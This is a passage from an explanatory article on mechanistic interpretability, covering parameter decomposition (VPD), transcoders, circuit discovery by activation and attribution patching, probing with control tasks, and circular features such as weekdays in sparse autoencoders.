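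VPD also addresses a fault in how SPD measures simplicity. One rank-one subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. Splitting it in two does not reduce the penalty on importance scores, because one of the halves is still needed each time. VPD adds a penalty of s·log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions. This penalty is 25.4 for one subcomponent needed at eight positions and totals 18.6 for two needed at four positions each, so splitting the subcomponent lowers it.

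### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972 of them. At each position in a text, an average of 205 subcomponents had an importance score above zero.

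| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Point in the model's training with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial removal | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with scores above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with scores above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The roughly 205 subcomponents at each position therefore perform only as well as the model did after 12% of its training. The figure for the sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 was similar, at 10%. However, VPD replaces matrices throughout the model, while the autoencoder replaced activations at a single layer, and the two models are too different for a close comparison.

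The results are worse under adversarial removal. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Shilov and colleagues had treated a divergence of 0.7 as enough to call a group of neurons necessary. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are therefore very important to this model.

### Comparison with transcoders

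To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLP blocks at once. VPD increased the loss less at the same sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP block or active parameters. The comparison gives VPD an advantage, however, because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer separately.

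When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its lead. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with 0.32–0.42 for VPD. But those transcoders received the original model's activations as input. When each one instead received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9–3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors did badly without them, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD's results stayed about the same in both tests, so its pieces depend less on the conditions in which they were trained.

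VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. The researchers trained versions with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents. Every version used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The requirement about selections explains the difference, because if VPD split one mechanism into many narrow versions, switching several of them on together would make the output too large.

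In a second test of splitting, 57% of the latents in a small set of transcoders had more than one close match in a larger set, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in two versions of VPD. This is weaker evidence, because VPD subcomponents from different runs often have no close match at all. To measure agreement between seeds, the researchers took each unit from one run, found the most similar unit in another, and averaged the cosine similarities:

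| Units compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| VPD reading vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD writing vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |

The similarity score for whole matrices looks especially low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing vectors. Untrained subcomponents score only 0.01 on the same measure, so different runs do learn somewhat similar subcomponents. But ordinary transcoders are much more consistent across runs.

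### Attention spread over several heads

Each attention block in the model has six heads. A head's score for a pair of positions depends on a query, computed at the position that is looking back, and a key, computed at the earlier position. VPD splits the matrices that produce them, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score = sum of (query reading × match between the pair × key reading)

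The match can depend on the distance between the two positions and differs from head to head.

In the second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would usually call it a previous-token head. But one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96% of tokens, produce this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. These results are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the location of the weights, since VPD's subcomponents can span all the heads by default.

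Another query subcomponent in this layer responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because two key subcomponents respond to those words. Together, the three subcomponents help the model recognise phrases such as "there is". This mechanism is crude, so a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Editing the model by hand

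If a subcomponent's role is clear, a researcher should be able to change the model's behavior by editing that subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They changed one subcomponent's writing vector to point towards the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

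The edit worked, and Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with a small adjustment to the same matrix, trained using a standard method called LoRA. With 947 training examples, the LoRA adjustment had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, although the decomposition had required a great deal of training. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

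### Cost and clustering

The model is tiny by current standards, but decomposing it took a lot of compute. The network that predicts importance scores is an eight-layer transformer. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger networks of this kind.

Researchers also have to decide which subcomponents belong to the same component. The toy networks made this easy because the expected mechanisms were known. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a clustering algorithm that starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to reduce this cost:

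cost = sum over groups of s(log₂k + αr)

Here k is the number of groups, s is the number of positions where a group matters, and r is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term measures how much information it takes to name the group, and the second measures how much it takes to describe the group's contents. The researcher chooses α, which sets the balance between them.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two equally common subcomponents each matter in half of the cases where the other does. The algorithm would merge them if α is below about 6.6. If they overlap in 80% of cases, the limit is about 27. With an α of 10, the algorithm would merge only the second pair, while with an α of 5 it would merge both. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they mostly studied single subcomponents, which were usually clear enough without clustering. The algorithm also considers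 only subcomponents that matter at the same position, so it can miss a mechanism whose query and key parts act at different positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, though they note that this assumes such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. A network may instead have many equally good decompositions, which would help explain why different seeds give different subcomponents. Another possible explanation is that training has not yet found a good decomposition, since the current one still fails under a strong adversary.

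## Joining units into a circuit

A list of units does not explain how a model does anything. Researchers also have to find out which units matter for a particular behaviour and how those units affect one another. The result is a circuit, whose nodes are units and whose edges are the connections between them. Olah and colleagues found their car circuit by reading weights, but a language model has far too many connections for that. Most researchers now follow a procedure like this one:

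1. Define the behaviour and a number that measures it.
2. Write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect.
3. Choose a kind of node, such as attention heads, neurons or SAE latents.
4. Score each node by its effect on the measured number, which researchers call attribution.
5. Keep the nodes that score above a threshold.
6. Test the circuit on inputs that played no part in finding it.

Subject–verb agreement is a common test case. After "The parents", a model should score "are" higher than "is". Researchers usually measure this with the logit difference, which is the correct verb's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the wrong verb's. If "are" has a logit of 9 and "is" has 6, the difference is 3. Changing "parents" to "parent" makes "is" the correct verb but keeps the rest of the input the same.

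### Activation patching

The most direct way to score a node is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on both inputs, saves the activations, and then reruns it on one input with only that node's activation replaced by its value from the other input.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Noising copies a node's activation from the run on "The parent" into the run on "The parents". If the logit difference falls, the node's original activation was needed. Denoising copies in the other direction and tests whether the node's activation is enough to restore the preference for "are".

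Suppose the model rates "are" as more likely than "is" only if nodes A and B both signal a plural. Noising either node breaks this behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B still signals a singular. If either node is enough by itself, denoising finds both nodes and noising finds neither.

Real models contain nodes that can replace each other. In a well-studied task called indirect object identification, a model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers disable an attention head that copies the name, backup heads take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled component looked much less important than it was.

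Patching also finds only nodes whose activity differs between the two inputs. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal nodes that distinguish the two politicians, but not nodes that establish that the answer is a country, because those nodes do the same thing in both runs.

### Estimating effects from slopes

Patching requires a separate run for every node, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

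estimated effect = slope × (new activation − old activation)

One backward pass through the model gives the slope of the logit difference for every node. The score Shilov and colleagues used to find communities of neurons is a version of this, with zero as the new activation.

The estimate is exact only if the effect follows a straight line. Suppose a neuron's activation, a, falls from 2 to 0. A later gated neuron multiplies two readings of it together, so it contributes a² to the logit difference. The common methods give these results:

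| Method | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0² − 2² | −4 |
| Attribution patching | 4 × (0 − 2) | −8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × (0 − 2) | −4 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 2 × (0 − 2) | −4 |
| Second-order correction | −8 + ½ × 2 × (0 − 2)² | −4 |

Attribution patching uses the slope of 4 at the starting point. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the old and new activations, which gives 2 here but takes a backward pass for each point. RelP needs only one backward pass. It replaces curved steps with straight-line versions that give the same output on the current input, and it halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two readings. The second-order correction adds a term for how quickly the slope changes.

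Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large these errors are in real models. For the five most important components in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching was off by an average of 20% of the range of true effects on indirect object identification, and by 53% on factual recall. Their second-order correction, applied in five small steps, reduced the error to 3.5% on the first task but only to 49% on the second. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit made of the top 20 heads by attribution score would have left it out. Researchers therefore use attribution scores to find candidates and real interventions to check them.

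### Faithfulness and completeness

To check a circuit, researchers ablate nodes, which means switching them off or replacing their activations, for example with averages. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Completeness measures how much survives when they ablate the circuit itself:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

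completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, M∖C is the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

For example, suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with every node ablated. Two circuits might give these results:

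| | Circuit X | Circuit Y |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference with only the circuit left | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Logit difference with the circuit ablated | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Faithfulness | 3.6/4 = 0.9 | 3.6/4 = 0.9 |
| Completeness | 0.4/4 = 0.1 | 2.8/4 = 0.7 |

Both circuits can produce most of the behaviour, but the model depends little on Y because other nodes can do the same job. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) warns that faithfulness alone cannot detect this.

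Researchers choose the threshold for keeping nodes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. Other researchers test a range of circuit sizes and report how the scores change.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues applied the procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence. Some were as short as "The parents", while others had more words before the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they scored nodes on 300 pairs of inputs and tested circuits of many sizes on 40 other pairs. They counted a neuron as a separate node at each position in the sentence, because its activity might matter at "secretaries" but not at "near".

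At similar levels of faithfulness and completeness, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries in the MLP blocks' outputs. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. RelP closed this gap, and with it about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

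Neurons had looked far worse in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison on the same task in a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the paper used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not an activation function had been applied to it. Its baseline for MLP blocks was therefore the block's output, which has no privileged basis.

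The choice of nodes affects circuit size because a single neuron inside the MLP usually changes nearly every entry of the MLP's output. Suppose a neuron's writing vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and its activation rises by 2. All four output entries then rise by 1. A circuit can represent this effect with one node if its nodes are neurons, but it needs four if its nodes are output entries, and in a large model it could need thousands. The earlier experiment showed that SAE latents give smaller circuits than arbitrary coordinates, but it did not compare the latents with neurons inside the MLP.

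Marks and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE circuits had another advantage, because they could include nodes for the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Arora and colleagues also allowed error nodes, so neurons matched the latents even though the latents had this advantage. This result removes one reason to prefer latents, but finding equally small circuits with both doesn't show which units the model computes with.

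### Finding the connections

Once researchers know which nodes matter, they still need to find the edges, or connections, between them. If patching shows that nodes A and B both matter, A might affect the answer only through B, or it might affect the answer directly while B receives A's output and strengthens the signal. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it changes A's activation only in the input to one chosen later node.

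Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and scored up to 500,000 connections between them for each example. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80%, far more than a person could read.

Many researchers test only the nodes and keep all of their outgoing connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this shortcut in five small models on a task of continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. The shortcut raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the discovery method selected. A high score for a set of nodes is therefore weak evidence that a diagram of their connections is right.

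*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) presents a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B that is small enough to follow, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons respond to plural subjects, and the head carries this information to the last position. The other eight neurons adjust the scores of the verbs, some of them in favour of the wrong verb.

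Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Copying in activations from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83% of the way to its value for that sentence. Yao and colleagues had found the circuit using template sentences, but on natural sentences from Wikipedia the figures were still 73% and 82%. They chose some of the neurons by hand. The circuit failed when they added an adverb to the templates.

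Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of five of the groups could alter the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. Before this analysis, they had excluded 12 neurons that appeared in their circuits for every dataset. Such neurons reveal little about a particular question, but the model may still need them to answer it.

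### How the size of a node changes the answer

A circuit for a task should use many of the same nodes on different examples of that task, and it should differ from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using five models with up to four billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, logic problems, indirect object identification and science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. A task's circuit contained the nodes they kept in at least half of the examples.

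They called the first property reuse and measured it as the average share of an example's nodes that belong to the task's circuit. If 21 of an example's 24 nodes belong to it, reuse is 87.5% for that example. They measured the other property with a specificity gap, which is the damage from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average damage from ablating another task's circuit. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 35 on average, the gap is 25 points.

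| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but not very specific to any particular task. Gemma 2 2B is an extreme case. It has 234 heads and blocks, so each example's circuit had 24 nodes. Only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks, and integrated gradients selected mostly MLP blocks for every task, so the circuits could hardly differ. The circuits in the Llama and Qwen models contained more heads than blocks, but their average specificity gaps were still at most 2.7 points. Nodes this large can hide real differences, because two tasks might use entirely different neurons in the same block.

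Examples of a task still have important neurons in common, despite the low reuse. Each example's circuit contained roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so 3.9% is still around 1,000 neurons, and ablating the shared neurons seriously reduced performance on most tasks. The result is therefore compatible with the 200-neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over sentences with the same template, which favours neurons that matter in many of them.

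Averaging across examples can also miss the nodes that determine the model's answer. On indirect object identification, ablating the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, but ablating each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence's template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

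SAE latents did not resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for heads and blocks. They were about as specific as neurons, although their circuits were roughly ten times smaller.

The scoring method also strongly affects which nodes end up in the circuit. When Li and Subramani used both methods on the same task, the two circuits of heads and blocks shared only 23% of their combined nodes. Integrated gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Whether several different circuits could explain a task equally well is a separate question.

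### What a good score leaves unexplained

A circuit shows which nodes matter but not how each one works. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six integrated gradients circuits shared 17 nodes, and 14 of these were MLP blocks that Li and Subramani did not analyse. Using smaller nodes reduces this problem but does not remove it. One neuron that ranked highly at the subject in the "secretaries" sentences has an automatically generated description that mentions chemical production for one pole and French verb forms for the other. The neuron's score shows it affects the choice of verb, but the description does not explain why.

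Yao and colleagues left the first MLP block out of their circuit because ablating it at the subject damaged much more than agreement. They suspect that this block constructs the information about singular and plural that their circuit only carries. They also left out a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition, although both carry part of the signal. RelP holds attention proportions fixed, so its scores can't explain why a head attends to the subject instead of another noun.

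A circuit's faithfulness score can mislead, because ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs that the circuit receives. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. They measured faithfulness by how closely each circuit matched the model's probabilities, then checked how often it gave acceptable answers on new prompts. For most tasks, an answer was acceptable if it matched the model's. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

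Some disagreement is expected, since a small change in probabilities can change the top answer. But Geng and colleagues also restored some of the signals from the intact model in 100 pairs for which the faithfulness ranking was wrong. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them, which suggests that the altered inputs partly caused the errors.

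## Recognising categories that fit the model poorly

A circuit can score well on faithfulness even if its units don't match the parts that the model computes with. Three kinds of mismatch are common, and they show themselves in different ways:

| Mismatch | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| The human concept is not the network's concept | A label stops predicting the unit on a different kind of text, or the same units serve tasks that people consider separate |
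| The assumed shape is wrong | Many units each respond to a small part of one range, such as neighbouring years |
| The unit is the wrong size | If it is too small, changing it alters only part of a behaviour. If it is too large, it matters for almost every task or combines unrelated concepts |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, changing a unit may have little effect because other units can replace it or because the model doesn't use it.

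### Labels based on the strongest examples

Researchers often label a neuron or latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They first ran BERT, an early transformer, on 164,246 sentences from Quora questions. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer suggested that it detected song titles. When the researchers switched to 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the strongest examples had nothing to do with song titles.

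The strongest examples show only the top of a neuron's range, and which examples those are depends on the collection. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for song titles, 4 for dates and 3 for place names. A researcher will see only song titles if the collection has enough of them, and only dates if it has enough dates but no song titles. A list of ten sentences would cover only 0.006% of the Quora collection. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports that the BERT neurons in this research showed an average of 2.5 patterns across four datasets. Sentences from the same dataset also tended to cluster together in activation space, so a neuron could respond to one property among Quora questions and another among Wikipedia sentences. Researchers can label a neuron more safely by using examples from its whole range and then testing the label on a different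 collection.

### Information that a model may not use

A researcher can also start from a concept and look for it in the activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property, or even that the activations represent it directly. If the activations identify the current word, a powerful probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

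Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a 7 and "eat" a 3. The model had no reason to learn these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

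selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe was about 94.3% accurate on real parts of speech and 74.5% accurate on random ones, a selectivity of only 19.8 percentage points. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe has found the property or something unrelated. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with about the same accuracy at part-of-speech tagging.

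A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

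Control tasks can also mislead. The probe with a selectivity of 19.8 points had looked the most selective in a different test. *Probing via Prompting* traces the conflict to the false assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. Each label depends only on the word, and the activations contain information about the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures both how compactly a probe can encode the labels and how accurately it predicts them, so a probe scores worse if it memorises them.

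Even a perfect probe with a good control shows only that the information is present in the activations. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count was odd or even were almost 100% accurate, while control probes stayed at 50%. Researchers would still have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses that information.

Williams and colleagues describe how this problem arose in research on lie detection. Probes could predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and some researchers called this the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised poorly. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and altered the activations to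 test whether the model's outputs changed too.

### Human meanings and learned directions

A probe tests for one concept at a time. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (November 2026), Hu, Cao and colleagues compared learned directions with a large collection of human concepts from HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe each entry's meaning using smaller units called sememes. The entries for "doctor" and "teacher", for example, might share a sememe for people. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the design that did best on their formal criteria for a basic unit, and recorded which latents each entry activated.

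For each sememe, they looked through the layers for the latent that best picked out the entries with that sememe. They scored each match with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the entries activating the latent that have the sememe, and recall is the share of the entries with the sememe that activate the latent. If 100 entries have a sememe and a latent activates on 20 of them and nothing else, precision is 1, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. Five such latents, each activating on a different 20 entries, would together have an F1 of 1.

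A single latent was enough for only about 1% of sememes. Most needed more than six latents, spread over different layers, and sememes that applied to more entries tended to need more. Combining latents improved recall without reducing precision, so single latents were usually narrower than the human concepts.

A search over many combinations will find some good matches by luck. If luck explained the results, combinations that drew on a wider range of layers might score higher, but the researchers found almost no correlation between layer range and score. Shuffling the sememes among the entries would be a more direct test. The result also describes SAE latents, which can split one feature into several, so the model itself may divide meanings less finely than the latents do. Some HowNet entries also lacked a sememe that clearly applied to them, and others had one that didn't seem to fit.

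If meanings are this spread out, editing one direction will often change only part of a concept or disturb other concepts that share the direction. Hu, Cao and colleagues suggest this may help explain why edits to a model's knowledge are often incomplete and have side effects.

### The same neurons for sums, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add numbers and to count months, which people usually think of as different tasks. When someone asks which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 rather than counting around a cycle of twelve, and later layers convert 14 to February.

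The researchers showed this by finding a small subspace that carries the answer at the last position and copying its activations between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they led to different numbers in the addition problem, which would not have happened if the model had already reduced them to a month.

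Most of this addition depends on 28 of the 14,336 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18. Removing them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that block reduced it only to 86%. The neurons the researchers identified for months, weekdays and hours were all among the 28, except one for hours.

Describing this mechanism requires a unit smaller than the whole block but larger than a single neuron. The 28 neurons form clusters, and each cluster represents the remainder when the sum is divided by one of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a sum of 14, the first four remainders are 0, 4, 4 and 14. Each neuron in a cluster writes a vector, and the direction of their total encodes the remainder. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the researchers switched off just these two, the model gave more probability to the numbers one below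 and one above the correct answer.

Such overlaps are easy to miss when researchers choose their prompts by task. Shilov and colleagues argue that choosing prompts this way assumes the model's computations follow human task categories. They searched ordinary text instead and found a group of eight addition neurons in layers 18 and 19 that also affects predictions outside arithmetic problems. After "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model predicts "three", but without these neurons it predicts "four".

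Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

### Features with more than one dimension

Most methods for finding features also assume that features have a particular shape. The linear representation hypothesis originally combined the claims that each feature lies along a single direction and that a model's activations are sums of a few such features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the first claim in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, arguing that some features need two or more dimensions.

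Any pair of ordinary features also fills two dimensions, so the researchers needed a rule for when the dimensions belong together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or are never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and breeds of dog as an example of parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because a point on a circle of radius one with an x of 0.6 must have a y of 0.8 or −0.8. Both coordinates are also non-zero almost everywhere on the circle.

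Engels and colleagues sorted SAE latents from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored how hard each cluster was to split into lower-dimensional features. The clusters for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each, the activations formed a circle with the days, months or years in order. The researchers were unsure why they had not found more interpretable multi-dimensional features.

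They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying in the other day's entire activation. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so finding a clear circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

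The circle and the addition neurons are compatible. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the word for the day throughout Llama-3.1-8B. At the last position, where the model does the addition, the circle did not reliably appear until layers 22–25, after the model had computed the sum. The circle therefore seems to represent the day in the question and, later, the day in the answer, while the calculation uses ordinary numbers.

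The claim that features add up is also in dispute. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, points out that "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". Adding a network that models combinations of latents reduced an SAE's reconstruction error by about 23%. But 95.5% of the network's correction came from its linear part, so the result is only weak evidence that features interact.

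### Why a sparse autoencoder breaks up a circle

Suppose an SAE has to rebuild points spread evenly around a circle of radius one. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE with four latents might point them right, up, left and down. A point at 45 degrees then needs two latents with activations of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. A latent that pointed directly at it would need an activation of only 1. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the nearest two, the average total is:

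average total activation = (n/π) × tan(π/n)

| Number of latents | Average total activation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a circular feature, adding latents lowers their total activation. The L1 penalty is proportional to this total, so extra latents keep reducing the loss, though by less each time. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle and found that the latents divided it into arcs. If the circle represents the days of the week, each latent may have a clear label, such as "Tuesday", but no single label shows that the days form a circle or that Wednesday comes next.

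Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE could use its latents to divide up common curved features instead of finding rarer ones. In one simulation, 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. But when they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide the shapes this way, and adding latents soon stopped helping. They don't know which case is closer to real models.

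In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as age, temperature and colour. In principle, a few latents that always activate together could cover each shape, but the five SAE designs they tested used many more, which activated over overlapping ranges. On a curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they activated for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

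A researcher who looks at only one of these latents could easily mislabel it. Changing one latent alone can also push the activation off the curve, to a value the model doesn't normally produce. Different training runs may divide the same curve differently. This fits with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which found that latents that don't recur across runs still span subspaces that do.

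To identify latents that represent parts of the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tend to activate together or to exclude each other. Grouping by similar direction works poorly because latents for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Their method recovered groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They regard it as a workaround until better methods exist.

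Looking for larger shapes can produce units that are too large. Dooms and Gauderis say in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) that they cherry-picked the shapes in their opening figure, but they also show four that they did not select. One of those four responds to words such as "global" and "international" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other.

### What lies between the days

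A curve drawn through a few points can also suggest meanings that the model does not represent. If the weekday circle were continuous, a point between Wednesday and Thursday might mean late on Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of such continuity in Mistral 7B, where adding "very late" moved a day's activation towards the next day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted days by similar amounts. They then had the model predict the hour after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally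 large change along a separate early–late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

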